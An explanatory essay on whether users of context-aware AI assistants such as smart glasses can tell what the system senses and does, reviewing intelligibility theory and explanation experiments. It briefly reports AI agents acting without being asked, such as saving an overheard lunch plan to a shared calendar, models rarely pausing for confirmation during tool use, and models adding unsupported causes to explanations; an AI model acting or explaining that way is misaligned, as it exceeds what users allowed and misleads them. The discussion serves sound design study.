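# Intelligibility of context-aware AI assistants: whether users can tell what a system is sensing and doing, and which feedback cues help

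## Context-aware assistants and what their users need to know

A context-aware assistant is a computer system that senses its user's situation and adapts to it, or acts on what it infers, often without a command. Current examples include smart speakers, camera glasses and pocket-sized AI note-takers. *Intelligibility and Accountability*, a 2001 paper by Bellotti and Edwards, notes that air conditioners and burglar alarms are also context-aware in a loose sense, since they respond to a room's temperature or to movement in it. The newer assistants respond to what people are doing, what they seem to want and whom they are with. Bellotti and Edwards argued that no system can sense or infer such things reliably, so users must be able to see what the system has concluded and step in. AI models have since become far better at these inferences, but they are still guessing, and users often can't see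 what they have guessed.

### From sensor to action

One example is Google's intelligent eyewear, a line of glasses engineered by Samsung with frames by Gentle Monster and Warby Parker. Pre-orders opened on November 12, 2026, and the glasses go on sale on December 10, at first only in the United States and South Korea, from $395 (Mehta, 2026, *You can finally pre-order Samsung’s smart glasses with Android XR*). These first models have microphones and speakers but no display. They also have a 12-megapixel camera (Izadi, 2026, *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair*). The glasses work with a phone, and their assistant is Gemini, Google's AI model.

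Suppose the wearer wants a coffee. She starts Gemini by saying "Hey Gemini" or tapping the frame (Schenck, 2026, *Google is officially entering its 'Hey Gemini' era*). The microphones pick up her request. The camera can capture what is in front of her, and the system also has her position and the direction she is facing, according to Google's May announcement (Izadi, 2026, *Intelligent eyewear is coming this fall*).

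The next step is inference, in which software turns the sound into words, then uses the words, the place and whatever it has stored about her to estimate what she wants. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence*, a survey by Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes how glasses usually split this work between a chip in the frame, which does the simpler processing, and a large model in a distant data center, which does the heavy reasoning. Then the system acts. In Google's example, Gemini prepares the order on the delivery service DoorDash while the phone stays in her pocket, and she only has to give the final confirmation. Last, she gets feedback, mostly as a voice in her ear but also through lights. Android Developers' *System UI*, Google's design guide for developers, lists two lights on every pair, one for the wearer and one for bystanders, which show what the device and its features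 are doing.

Zhang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *From Seeing to Acting*, write the same chain as a function. Slightly simplified, it is

(*y*, *s*′, *α*) = *F*(*o*, *s*, *q*; *B*)

Here *o* is the recent stream of observations, *s* is the system's memory of the wearer and her surroundings, *q* is her stated or inferred intent, and *B* is the budget of battery, heat, weight and network connection. The function returns feedback *y*, an updated memory *s*′ and, optionally, an action *α*. Only *y* is addressed to the wearer, and the formula does not require it to report the other two outputs. The glasses can therefore add to their record of her habits or prepare an order without telling her.

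At the end of 2026, such products answer questions about what the wearer is looking at, translate speech and signs, give directions and take pictures. Some assistants now also run errands through the user's accounts. Meta's agent Muse, launched in September, drafts and sends email and looks for deals once the user authorizes it (Schenck, *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*, 2026). It can also order groceries or call customer service (ABC News, *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent*, 2026). Meta has built a pocket device for Muse, the Muse Charm, and plans to bring the agent to its glasses too, Shanklin reported in September (*Meta's Muse AI agent is coming to its AI glasses*, 2026).

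A bad guess does more harm when an assistant has access to a user's accounts. Zhang and colleagues point out that a user can simply repeat a question that got a wrong answer, whereas an unauthorized purchase or a false memory can affect her and other people long afterward.

### Why the chain is hard to see

On a desktop computer, the user knows what she has put in because she typed or clicked it. With smart glasses, she says the wake phrase or taps deliberately, but most other input, such as where she stands, which way her head points and what is in view, is collected without any deliberate act. Yuan and colleagues describe intent in this setting as often implicit and brief, so the system has to distinguish a command from a passing remark, idle curiosity or a moment when help would be unwelcome.

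Glasses that are "asleep" may still be sensing. Some, including models from Xiaomi and RayNeo, pair a fast processor with a low-power one. In such designs, Yuan and colleagues explain, a small chip keeps monitoring for wake words and head movement while the main processor lies dormant, until the device detects either the user's intent or an event in the surroundings. A wearer who thinks her glasses are off until she speaks is therefore slightly mistaken. She would be much more mistaken about the prototype that the Financial Times described in July 2026. According to *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Meta is reportedly testing glasses that collect sound continuously and take a photograph every few seconds, so that the wearer can later ask about what they saw or heard.

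Many of these devices also have no display, including six of the 12 commercial glasses that Yuan and colleagues tabulate. In *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing*, Gao, Sui and colleagues (2026) cite market research reporting that worldwide shipments of displayless glasses rose by 210% from 2023 to 2024, and a forecast that annual shipments will roughly double between 2026 and 2030. A screen can keep a status message visible until someone looks at it, but a spoken message is gone once it ends, and a small light can convey perhaps two or three meanings. Bellotti and Edwards noted early on that progress bars, hourglass icons and blinking cursors seem natural, but that designers had to invent them to resolve users' confusion. They expected that confusion was likely to return on devices without these cues.

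The third difficulty is that a sensor's name is a poor guide to what a system can learn from it. ActSonic, a research system included in the survey by Yuan and colleagues, uses miniature speakers and microphones on a pair of eyeglasses to recognize what the wearer is doing from reflections of sound too high to hear. Another system, GazeTrak, uses sound to estimate where the eyes are pointing, and a third, EgoEgo, reconstructs whole-body motion from head movement. These are laboratory results and don't show that glasses on sale can do the same, but the systems use kinds of hardware that commercial frames already carry. A notice that "the microphone is on" would be accurate for ActSonic, but its wearer would learn almost nothing from it, because most people would expect a microphone to pick up speech.

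### What a thermostat gets right

Bellotti and Edwards worked out what users need by considering a much simpler machine, an air-conditioning system. It can measure a room's temperature but cannot determine whether the room is too hot, because that depends on who is in it. A homeowner just back from a jog may find her regular setting stifling, so she needs a thermostat to change it. The thermostat's display of the target temperature matters as much. If the room feels very hot while the display shows a reasonable temperature, she can work out that the cooling has failed.

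If a thermostat showed no number, or were placed where its user could not find it, the system might still run perfectly from an engineer's point of view, but the user could not tell a broken machine from a bad setting.

The deduction requires only a number on the wall, her own sense of how warm the room is, and a rough idea that the machine is supposed to make the two match. Glasses give her less information. Google suggests asking Gemini for reviews of the restaurant one is walking past. If the system has picked out the place next door, the spoken reply may sound just as confident, and the wearer has no way to check it unless it includes the restaurant's name.

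Bellotti and Edwards named the quality that the thermostat has, and most of the later literature has to be read with their term in mind. *Intelligibility* is a system's ability to show its users, in their words, "what they know, how they know it, and what they are doing about it". They paired it with *accountability*, which concerns other people. When a system carries or records someone's actions, that person must be visible and answerable to those whom the actions affect. The two can come apart. A pair of glasses might keep its wearer informed of everything it senses and leave the stranger across the table with no idea that it senses anything. (The design principles that the two authors built on this pair of terms are a subject of their own.)

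A *state cue* is a light, sound, vibration or on-screen sign that indicates what the system is doing now. On Meta's glasses, a white light on the front blinks while the wearer captures a photo or video for the gallery, and the wearer hears a shutter sound (Meta, 2026). Such a cue covers part of "what they are doing" in the definition of intelligibility, but not what the system knows or how it came to know it.

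*Sense of control*, which some studies call sense of agency, is a person's feeling that they, and not the system, decide what happens. It differs from the control a person actually has. Bellotti and Edwards judged actual control by how easily the user gets the outcome she wants, whether or not she supervises every step. Their example of a failure was automatic correction in Microsoft Word. It infuriated people they knew, more because it was so hard to stop or fix than because it acted without being asked.

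### Notice, understand, predict, control

Any cue or explanation raises four questions: whether the user notices it, whether she understands it, whether it helps her predict the system better, and whether she feels more in control or actually has more control. Success on one does not imply success on the next, and a good deal of confusion about feedback design comes from assuming that it does.

Users may not notice that a system is sensing them because it gives no sign of doing so. In the early 1990s, researchers at the EuroPARC laboratory tried out PEPYS, a system that recorded people's activities and drew conclusions about them. The conclusions were frequently wrong, and the system gave no immediate feedback. One of the two researchers who gave the thermostat example took part in the evaluation and was surprised to learn that PEPYS had been tracking her movements before she volunteered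 to use it. This is a single anecdote, but it involved a specialist in this subject.

More often, there is a cue, but it works only for some people. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that critics of the light on Meta's glasses say some people cannot see it well in daylight and others do not recognize what the blinking means. A brighter light would help only with the first problem. People also need to know what a cue does not cover. Meta ties its light to content captured for the gallery. Google's wording about its own light may not cover every case in which Gemini analyzes live video without saving a picture, according to eWeek's *Google’s Android XR Glasses Add Tamper Detection, but Key Privacy Questions Remain*. A bystander who knows that the light means recording could therefore still be wrong to assume that the camera is idle when the light is off.

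Predicting what a system will do requires more than reading its present state. The homeowner can predict what will happen if she lowers the thermostat by three degrees, even on a day hotter than any she has seen. A wearer may know what each light on her glasses means but not whether the system will treat a remark to a friend as a request. Conversely, someone who has used a device for a year may predict its behavior well from habit without ever looking at the light. An experimenter can test prediction directly by describing a new situation and asking people what the system will do.

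Users can have more or less control over an assistant than they feel they have. Muse comes with a second agent, Sentinel, which Schenck says is meant to stop Muse from doing anything online that the user has not approved. If Sentinel works, it gives the user more control, but she may not feel any difference because it runs in the background. Being asked to confirm the coffee order, by contrast, makes her feel in charge, but if the voice in her ear asks only whether to go ahead, without reading out the order, she may approve the wrong drink.

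A cue can succeed on the first two questions and still leave people uneasy. Bellotti and Edwards describe a system at Apple Computer that played sounds when other users opened the public folders on a person's hard drive. Some people were disturbed to learn how often strangers looked in their folders, and a few felt invaded. The story is secondhand, but it is hard to call the cue a failure, because the folders had always been open and their owners now knew enough to close them. A study that measured only how comfortable people felt would have counted the cue as a failure.

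### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied these questions with several methods, each better suited to some questions than others. Design theory uses argument and revealing examples to work out what users should be able to find out, but it cannot establish how many of them do. Controlled experiments can change a single light or sentence of explanation and count the people who notice it or who correctly predict the assistant's behavior afterward, though participants usually know they are being watched. Small trials give a handful of people a working prototype, often for a short time. This is long enough to learn their impressions of the assistant as a whole, but seldom long enough for the novelty to wear off. Diaries, interviews and recordings from homes capture habits and mistaken beliefs that develop over months, but rarely show which feature caused them.

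Surveys record what people say they want or would do. Manufacturers' documents describe what a light is meant to signal, not how passersby interpret it.

These kinds of evidence are best weighed separately. If they are pooled, readers may take a high rate of noticing in a laboratory as evidence that users feel in control at home, even though nobody has measured that.

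## The theory of intelligible and accountable systems

Bellotti and Edwards begin their argument with an example in which someone in a building full of sensors wants to talk to a colleague, and the building's system knows where she is. The system could connect them at once, tell her who is calling and ask her permission, or reply that she is busy. The right choice may depend on whether she is in a library or her bedroom, whether she is giving a lecture or writing her resignation letter, how she gets on with the caller, and what she is wearing. Sensors can detect her location but are much less useful for determining the rest.

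### The argument for deferring to the user

The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The right action often depends on human facts, such as a person's mood, her purposes and her relationship with whoever else is involved.
2. A system cannot reliably sense or infer these facts, because people improvise.
3. So the person has to make the decision, or at least be able to overrule it.
4. She can do that only if she understands what the system has concluded, what it is about to do and whom that will affect.
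5. The system must therefore show her these things and defer to her.

Most of the dispute is about step 2. The idea that people improvise comes from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who argued that people use a plan more like a map than a script. Machines work well in a narrow range of conditions. A Boeing 777 can more or less fly itself, but it took 10,000 people four years to develop, and an airliner's operating conditions are far more regular than an office's. Relations between people are even harder for machines to handle. A system may have a record that one person manages another, but not of whether she trusts him, or with what. Designers of the time often proposed that people at a meeting should share their notes automatically, but Bellotti and Edwards found that many people were uncomfortable sharing notes at all.

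Letting people tell the system about themselves, for example by setting their status to "busy", is an unreliable way around the problem. Earlier studies had found that people forget to do this, even for something as stable as whose calls they are willing to take.

The paper contains a weaker and a stronger version of step 2. The weaker version is that sensors miss some of the relevant facts. The stronger version is that human motives are impossible to model accurately, and that systems relying on clever machine interpretation are "destined to fail". The conclusion needs only the weaker version, and the stronger one has become less plausible since the paper was published.

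### Sensing kept apart from action

The 2001 paper was a reply to an article in the same journal issue, in which Dey, Salber and Abowd proposed building context-aware applications from ready-made parts. "Widgets" collect data from sensors, "interpreters" turn the data into facts such as "a meeting is under way", and "aggregators" gather and store those facts. The application then receives the result. This saves programmers from dealing with sensors directly, and Bellotti and Edwards agreed that it was useful.

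They objected that an application that receives only a conclusion cannot explain it. Suppose software at a conference starts sharing notes among people who seem to be together. "Together" means within line of sight if the underlying components use infrared, but only nearby if they use radio, which could include someone in the next room. A user deciding whether to join needs to know which meaning applies, but the application cannot show her if it has no access to how the components reached their result.

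The fairly modest remedy was that programmers should be able to make the shared components report to higher layers what they sensed and how they interpreted it. A modular system can do this if each part passes on its evidence along with its conclusion.

The problem has probably grown since. In current glasses, several devices and outside services share the work, and different companies may run them.

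### Four principles, and four questions about data

From the argument, Bellotti and Edwards drew four principles for designers:

- **Inform.** Show users what the system can do and how it currently understands the situation.
- **Provide feedback.** This includes *feedforward*, information given before an action about what the action will do, and *confirmation*, information given during or after an action about what is happening or has happened.
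- **Enforce identity and action disclosure.** Let people see who else is present or active through the system, what those others are doing and what they have done.
- **Provide control.** Let users govern actions that affect them, especially where people's interests conflict.

A designer may set any of these principles aside, but only deliberately and for a reason. The principles still inspire new work, including *The Pen* (2026), an ear-worn prototype.

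Bellotti and Sellen (1993) developed much of this scheme before the 2001 paper, in *Design for Privacy in Ubiquitous Computing Environments*. They worked at the EuroPARC laboratory in Cambridge, England, where a system called RAVE put a camera, monitor, microphone and speaker in every office. Colleagues could glance into one another's rooms for a few seconds, make video calls or leave a connection open indefinitely. Bellotti and Sellen described two ways this disrupted normal social interaction. In *disembodiment*, the technology removes cues such as posture and gaze, so people may not know what they are conveying, or may watch others without being visible themselves. In *dissociation*, people see the result of an action but cannot tell who did it. The third principle in the 2001 paper addresses both problems.

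Their solution was to provide feedback and control over four things that happen to information about a person:

- *Capture*: what the system picks up, and when.
- *Construction*: what the system does with the information inside, such as storing it, combining it with other data or interpreting it.
- *Accessibility*: which people and which software can get at it.
- *Purpose*: what they use it for.

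Purpose differs from the other concerns because technical feedback cannot report it directly. Someone's reasons for viewing a recording are in her head, so others must infer them from what she views and how she uses it. Bellotti and Sellen thought technical control over purposes was infeasible and relied on social pressure instead.

They considered feedback about capture the most important, since people who know what a camera is picking up can adjust their behavior. That ranking suits an AI assistant less well than a video link, because people know roughly what a video picture will show, but the wearer of a device like ActSonic would not guess what its microphones reveal.

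PEPYS, the EuroPARC tracking system, failed on the first two questions because it gave people no sign that it was recording them (capture) or interpreting the records (construction). According to Bellotti and Edwards, incidents of unannounced tracking caused some bad feeling among researchers at the laboratory. Yet Bellotti and Sellen report that people in the same laboratory worried little about RAVE, which had cameras in every office. RAVE played a sound when someone glanced in, and users controlled who could connect. This contrast fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. Feedback may explain only part of the difference, since RAVE was also more useful to its users and a culture of trust had grown up around it.

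### Matching control to doubt

Bellotti and Edwards expected two complaints. If systems may not act for people, there is little point in having them. If they must ask first, they will pester people all day. The reply was a rule that adjusts the user's involvement to how sure the system can be of what she wants:

- When doubt is slight, the system acts and gives her an effective way to correct it.
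- When doubt is significant, it proposes an action and she confirms it.
- When it has no real basis for a guess, it offers her the available choices.

By this standard, Microsoft Word's automatic correction went wrong because it treated every case as one of slight doubt.

Researchers who work on AI agents have since put the middle case into mathematics. One approach in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, is for the agent to ask only when the best available question would teach it more than the interruption costs. In symbols, it asks when

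max over *q* of *I*(*θ*; *A*<sub>*q*</sub>) > *c*

where *θ* is what the user wants, *q* is a possible question, *A*<sub>*q*</sub> is the user's answer, *I* is the expected reduction in uncertainty about *θ*, and *c* is the cost of asking.

Read literally, the 2001 rule considers only doubt, not harm. Suppose a question takes the user three seconds and undoing a mistake takes thirty. Acting first then saves time on average as long as the system is wrong less than 10% of the time. If a mistake takes an hour to undo, the threshold falls below 0.1%. The numbers are invented, but they show that "slight" doubt cannot mean a fixed probability. The survey does note that deferring in time is more valuable when errors are irreversible.

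It also leaves out permission. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) treats permission as a separate reason to ask, which can apply even when the agent knows every fact. The benchmark has 156 short scenarios, many in pairs that differ in one feature. In one pair, an agent is about to make the same calendar change, but it has been told either to move a meeting to 3 PM or only to look for conflicts and report them. Across the 12 pairs of this type, ten AI models were 78 to 100 percentage points less likely to act when nobody had asked for the change. The share of human judges' votes for acting fell less, from 81% to 53%. There were only three judges, all computer science students, so this is weak evidence about what users would tolerate. It does suggest that people disagree about when unrequested help is welcome, and a designer cannot settle that by measuring the agent's uncertainty more accurately.

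A system may also fail to follow a rule it has. In Pochampally's tests, every model stopped to ask less often when carrying out a task with tools than when only judging a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. But three of the models followed explicitly written rules almost perfectly, so it seems safer to spell out when an assistant must ask for confirmation than to let the model decide.

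### An overheard lunch

A woman wearing smart glasses is having coffee with a friend. The friend asks, "Thursday at noon, then?" and she says, "Sure." Without any command from her, the assistant in the glasses picks up the exchange, interprets it as an appointment and adds it to her calendar, which her colleagues can also see.

| Question | What the wearer needs to know | A cue that would answer it |
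|---|---|---|
| Capture | The microphone picked up the conversation, including her friend's voice | A recording light, or a tone when listening begins |
| Construction | The assistant read "Sure" as a firm agreement and saved an entry, and perhaps the audio too | A spoken "Adding lunch on Thursday at noon", and an entry that shows the words it came from |
| Accessibility | Her colleagues can see the entry, and the company that runs the model may have the recording | A "visible to your team" label, and a list of who holds the audio |
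| Purpose | The entry may serve only as a reminder, or may also feed restaurant advertising | A stated policy, and a note on any suggestion that draws on the entry |

A *recording indicator*, a state cue that shows a camera or microphone is capturing, answers only the first question. It may answer it incompletely, since a plain light does not distinguish sound from pictures. The light also does not show how long the assistant keeps the audio or whether it heard the words correctly. In 1993, Bellotti and Sellen considered a status light beside a camera. They liked its low cost but feared that people would not notice it.

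The friend gets less feedback than the wearer. He may be able to tell from a light on the frame that the glasses are recording, but he cannot hear the voice in her ear or see the label on her calendar. If the assistant sent him an invitation showing that it had created the entry from their conversation, he would learn something about construction and could object. The third principle is meant to ensure this kind of disclosure.

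The rule about doubt leads to different actions depending on how definite the plan is. If the friends settle on a day, a time and a place, the assistant might add the lunch and let her remove it with a one-word reply. If one of them says "Thursday might work", it should ask her first. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes a good way to ask, in which the agent prepares the action, states exactly what it will change, and waits for approval. If the friends agree only to have lunch sometime, the assistant could suggest a few days when she is free or stay silent. It should not invent a date, because filling in missing details means deciding for her.

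When Word makes a wrong correction, the person typing can see it immediately, but a wrong calendar entry may go unnoticed for days. Being able to correct a mistake helps only if the user notices it in time. So an assistant on glasses, unlike a word processor, probably has to announce its actions even when its confidence in them is fairly high.

### Building explanations into a system

A programmer can't tell from principles of this kind what to build. In 2010, Vermeulen, Vanderhulst and colleagues described *PervasiveCrystal*, software that lets people in a room full of sensors ask why something happened, or why it didn't. In their example, a museum visitor waves at a screen to start a movie and the lights go out. He opens a menu of recent events on a handheld guide and picks "Why did the lights go out?" The answer is that a movie started, and that it started because a camera sensed motion.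 He can then turn the lights back on with one button or open a panel to adjust them.

The software can answer because each thing the room does follows from a rule of the form "when this event occurs, and this condition holds, do that". Programmers label the rules in plain language and mark which events each one can cause. To explain an event, the software finds the recently run rule that could have caused it, identifies its trigger, and repeats the search for that trigger. Many rules also include an opposite action, so the software can undo what they did. "Why not" questions are harder because an event that never happened leaves no record, so the software has to check every rule that could have caused it for a missing trigger or unmet condition.

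Five volunteers tried an early version in an interactive museum room. All five found the causes of the events they were asked about, and three changed the room's behavior without hints. The motion sensor kept firing, and each firing added a question to the menu, which soon filled up. The volunteers also found it hard to predict what would happen when they pressed buttons marked only "undo" and "do", so the team relabeled them with the specific action, such as "Turn on lights". In Bellotti and Edwards's terms, the first labels lacked feedforward. Four of the five volunteers could program, and all had been told to look for causes, so the trial shows that the method can work but not that ordinary visitors would choose to use it.

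Vermeulen then sorted design remedies by when they reach the user. Feedforward comes before an action, *slow-motion feedback* comes during it, and answers to "why" questions come after it. In slow-motion feedback, the system deliberately acts slowly enough for someone to notice and step in. A smart home might brighten the lights gradually, so that a person coming in late can stop them before they wake someone on the sofa. For the overheard lunch, the glasses could announce what they are about to add and wait a few seconds for an objection. This falls between the first two levels of the 2001 rule, because the wearer doesn't have to answer but can object before the entry exists.

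PervasiveCrystal works only where people have written the rules, as Vermeulen and colleagues acknowledge. A neural network has no such list to read from.

### Whether better inference weakens the argument

Since 2001, machines have become much better at interpreting what people mean, which Bellotti and Edwards thought they would do badly. A current model can follow a café conversation and work out what "the usual place" means from earlier ones. This counts heavily against the claim that systems built on clever interpretation are bound to fail. It also changes what their rule recommends, because an assistant that is nearly always right about lunch plans should ask the user about fewer of them.

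It is still uncertain how often assistants correctly guess what a user wants. In *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025) gave models recordings from a wearer's point of view and asked what the wearer wanted. The models' answers were relevant only 55% of the time. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) reports that on a multiple-choice version, people scored 93% and the best model 84%. Newer models would presumably do better.

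In *ProactEgoMem*, Liao, Kokowski and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in which a model watches a video stream and must decide, without being asked, when to notify the wearer or start tracking something, such as a running faucet. Even the best models they tested failed to do this accurately and on time. But the main timing score allowed an error of only 0.2 seconds, although the models received one video frame per second, and the researchers did not test the most capable models of late 2026. Results like these may not last, so it would be unwise to rest the case for intelligibility on them.

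Even a more accurate model would lack facts that are not in the recording. The woman in the café may have said "Sure" to be polite, with no intention of going, and her words and tone could be the same either way. A model that knew her well might guess right more often, but she could quickly say whether she meant it. Accuracy also does not give the assistant permission to share. Even if it correctly infers that she means to go, she may not want her colleagues to see the lunch.

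More capable inference also makes construction a bigger worry. A system that can infer a person's health or the state of her marriage can disclose far more than one that uses the same sensors to determine only her location. When mistakes become rare, people may stop looking for them, so the few that remain could be harder to catch.

An assistant that explains itself may imply more than its data can support. In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three models explain unusual days in college students' lives, using data on activity, sleep and mood. They checked 14,922 explanations for 16 forms of this overreach. The models usually described the unusual day correctly but often added a cause, such as stress, that the data did not establish. With an open prompt, the average explanation contained between two and three of the 16 forms. Telling the models to stay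 within the evidence cut the overreach scores by roughly 40% overall.

Supplying more data helped in two of the three datasets but made no difference in the one with the most detail about students' lives, which gave the models plenty of material for a plausible story. All three models were small, so the rates may not carry over to better ones. But the result bears on the old objection to components that pass on only their conclusions, because an assistant can give a fluent reason without showing the user what its conclusion is based on. For the calendar entry, the sentence the microphone picked up would be better evidence than a paragraph about why the assistant thought she wanted lunch.

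### Whether feedback spoils technology meant for the background

The other challenge comes from an ideal that many designers of such systems share. Mark Weiser, the computer scientist who set out the vision of ubiquitous computing in 1991, held that a good tool is invisible, meaning that its user thinks about the task and not the tool. Glasses that announced every inference would fall far short of this ideal, because they would keep drawing the user's attention away from the task.

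Chalmers probably gives the best answer in *A Historical View of Context*. He draws on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, from whom Weiser took the idea of tools that drop out of attention. A skilled carpenter does not think about his hammer, but he once had to learn to use it, and he will look at it again if its head comes loose. People stop noticing a tool through examining, learning and repairing it, so a system they can never examine is harder to get used to. Chalmers adds that this does not excuse a tool that always demands attention. He also sees a difficulty in opening a system up to its users. It cannot reveal everything all the time, so someone has to choose what to show, and that choice shapes how people understand the system.

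The thermostat displays its number without interrupting anyone, and people can check it when they wonder why the room is hot. Much of what the wearer needs to know about her lunch could be available in the same way, for example in a log that she opens when something surprises her. The rule about doubt then limits interruptions to actions that are uncertain or hard to undo.

Bellotti and Sellen listed 11 criteria for judging a design and admitted that some of them compete. Two of the criteria were that people should notice feedback and that it should not distract or annoy them. In EuroPARC's common room, a monitor beside the camera showed passersby their own image, which was clear but could be distracting. A mannequin called Toby that held the camera on its shoulder was easier to ignore but could not show whether the camera was on. In an earlier version, the camera was inside Toby's head,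 and some visitors thought the laboratory was hiding it on purpose.

Familiarity can also make users forget that a system is sensing them. RAVE's users tended to forget about connections that stayed open for a long time. If a colleague switched off his own camera, it was easy to forget that he could still see them. A signal given only when sensing starts may therefore fail on a device that senses all day, especially for the people most familiar with it.

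Chalmers's answer also works better for wearers than for bystanders. A wearer has months to learn what her glasses do and stop thinking about them, while a friend who meets her for coffee may have only that one meeting and can't open her log.

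## Experiments on which explanations users want and which help

Between 2009 and 2011, Brian Lim and Anind Dey of Carnegie Mellon University studied whether people want explanations without being prompted, and which kinds help. Some of their experiments were large enough to compare one kind of explanation with another. Designers can't learn the answer to either question from Bellotti and Edwards, who argued for intelligibility from examples, or from the PervasiveCrystal trial, whose five volunteers were told to look for causes.

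### What people ask for

In *Assessing Demand for Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications* (2009), Lim and Dey gave 250 people scenarios about four context-aware applications. Of these, 72.5% wanted more information, most often about how the application worked. Only 10% asked about controlling it, and 1.7% asked how certain it was.

The figure for control looks low given that control is one of the theory's four principles, but the method may explain some of this. People reading about an application in a scenario have no wrong calendar entry to delete or ringing phone to silence, and they may not think to ask for information they have never seen a product give. Lim and Dey's second experiment tested these wants better because it asked about named kinds of information. The software they built afterward could also answer questions about certainty.

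The 72.5% counts people, not occasions. In a separate study, 14 people kept diaries for two weeks about everyday software that tailored itself to them, and they wanted an explanation in only 7% of their entries. The two results are compatible. If someone wants an explanation on 7% of occasions, and the occasions are independent, the chance of wanting at least one in 18 occasions is 1 − 0.93<sup>18</sup>, or about 73%. So an assistant probably needs to have explanations ready for most of its users but should seldom volunteer them. The diary study concerned software whose mistakes had minor consequences, and people might well want explanations more often from an assistant that spends their money.

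### Eight questions and a small decision tree

Earlier systems could answer only a few kinds of question. *How it Works* (Tullio, Dey and colleagues, 2007) reports a six-week study of office displays that estimated whether a manager was free to talk and showed the sensor readings behind the estimate. PervasiveCrystal could answer "why" and "why not" questions. *Design of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application* (Lim and Dey, 2011) uses the more general Intelligibility Toolkit, which automatically generates answers to eight kinds of question.

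A small example shows how the eight differ. Suppose a wearable device decides whether its wearer is exercising. It uses a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no tests in which each answer leads either to another test or to a conclusion. The thresholds here are invented:

1. Is her heart rate above 110 beats a minute? If not, she is not exercising.
2. If it is, is she moving faster than 6 kilometers an hour? If so, she is exercising.
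3. If she is slower than that, is her body temperature above 37.5 °C? If so, she is exercising, perhaps on a stationary bicycle. If not, she is not exercising.

The wearer's heart rate is 125, her speed is 3 kilometers an hour and her temperature is 37.0 °C. The device classifies her as not exercising.

| Question | Answer for this reading |
|---|---|
| What? | Not exercising |
| Inputs? | Heart rate 125, speed 3 km/h, temperature 37.0 °C |
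| Outputs? | Exercising, or not exercising |
| Why? | Heart rate is above 110, speed is not above 6 and temperature is not above 37.5 |
| Why Not "exercising"? | Speed is not above 6; or, temperature is not above 37.5 |
| How To get "exercising"? | Heart rate above 110, plus either speed above 6 or temperature above 37.5 |
| What If speed were 8? | Exercising |
| Certainty? | 85%, if 85% of past readings that took this path came from people at rest |

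To answer a Why question, the software retraces the branches that the reading followed and lists the test results along the way. Any other reading that meets the same three conditions will lead to the same conclusion, so the answer applies to those readings too.

A Why Not explanation takes more work to produce, as it did in PervasiveCrystal. The software has to find every path that ends in "exercising" and compare each one with the path the reading took. This tree has only three tests, but two of its paths end in "exercising". The wearer's heart rate is high enough for both, but she is too slow for one and too cool for the other. Both explanations are correct, so the software must show both or choose between them. A large tree could produce dozens of explanations for why the system didn't detect exercise.

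### Which explanations help people predict

Lim, Dey and Daniel Avrahami tested several of these types in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009), first with 53 people and then with 158. They showed participants examples of what a system like the exercise detector did. Some participants also saw one type of explanation, and others saw none. All then took a test of how well they understood the system.

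Participants who had seen Why explanations answered correctly 80.0% of the time, compared with 74.2% for those who had seen Why Not explanations and 61.7% for those who had seen none. The Why group also reported more trust. What If and How To explanations did not raise accuracy.

The gain of about 18 percentage points from Why explanations is good evidence that they help people predict the system, which is the third of the four questions about a cue. The test measured accuracy by having participants use what they had learned, which is a much stronger measure than their own reports of how well they understood. Participants were also randomly assigned, so it is hard to attribute the difference to anything but the explanations.

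Why Not explanations probably did less well because they contain less information. In the example above, a wearer who hears only that her temperature is too low learns nothing about the heart-rate threshold. What If adds one more case without giving a reason, so its value depends on how well the user chooses cases. The How To result is harder to explain, since a complete How To answer contains the whole rule. Perhaps people learn a rule more easily when they see it applied to a particular reading than when it is stated in general form.

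It is less clear how much users would benefit outside the experiment. Participants did not wear the detector. They studied its behavior with nothing else to do, and the system was simple enough to learn in one sitting. A runner whose watch fails to log her run may only glance at a one-line explanation while she waits to cross a road, and she may not need to predict the watch's behavior again for a week. The experiment also ensured that participants paid attention to the explanations, and it did not measure the drawbacks of a badly timed one. A ten-second spoken answer to a Why question might improve a wearer's understanding but still be unwelcome during a conversation.

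### Explanations on a real phone

Lim and Dey moved closer to everyday use with Laksa, a working prototype that shows a person's contacts whether she is available. A phone in her front pocket estimates where she is, how she is moving, and whether the sound around her is talking, music or background noise. Laksa combines these estimates with her calendar, her ringer setting and who is asking, because she may be available to family but not to coworkers.

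The toolkit could explain all of this, but ordinary users could not have understood many of the explanations. Lim and Dey therefore renamed "spectral entropy" as "pitch pureness" and "low-energy frame rate" as "periods of silence", and left out some measurements. They also dropped What If questions about sound, since nobody can deliberately change the entropy of a room's noise, but kept them for the overall judgment about availability.

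The remaining explanations differ in how well a user can check them. To explain why the phone has placed a user in her office, Laksa draws a map with one circle around its estimate of her position and another around the area she has labeled "Office". If the circles overlap in the wrong place, she can see whether the phone's estimate is wrong or she drew the office too large. Like the homeowner diagnosing her thermostat, she can compare the explanation with what she already knows, in this case where she is standing.

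Laksa's explanation for sound might report that 48% of what the phone recorded was relatively silent and that the pitches ranged from 1,140 to 2,623 hertz. Even if these figures are accurate, few people know whether they are typical of music or speech. Laksa can play the pitches aloud and show average values for each kind of sound, which helps, but the user still has to trust the comparison.

To recognize sound, Laksa uses a naive Bayes classifier, a method that adds up separate pieces of evidence. In its standard form, the comparison between talking and music is

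ln [*P*(talking | *f*) / *P*(music | *f*)] = ln [*P*(talking) / *P*(music)] + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ln [*P*(*f*<sub>*i*</sub> | talking) / *P*(*f*<sub>*i*</sub> | music)]

*f* stands for all the measured features of the sound and *f*<sub>*i*</sub> for one of them, such as volume. The first term on the right reflects how common talking and music are in general. Each later term is positive if the feature's value is more typical of talking and negative if it is more typical of music. If the total is above zero, talking is more likely than music. Laksa draws the features' contributions as bars pointing in opposite directions, so a user who asks why it did not detect talking can see which features counted against talking.

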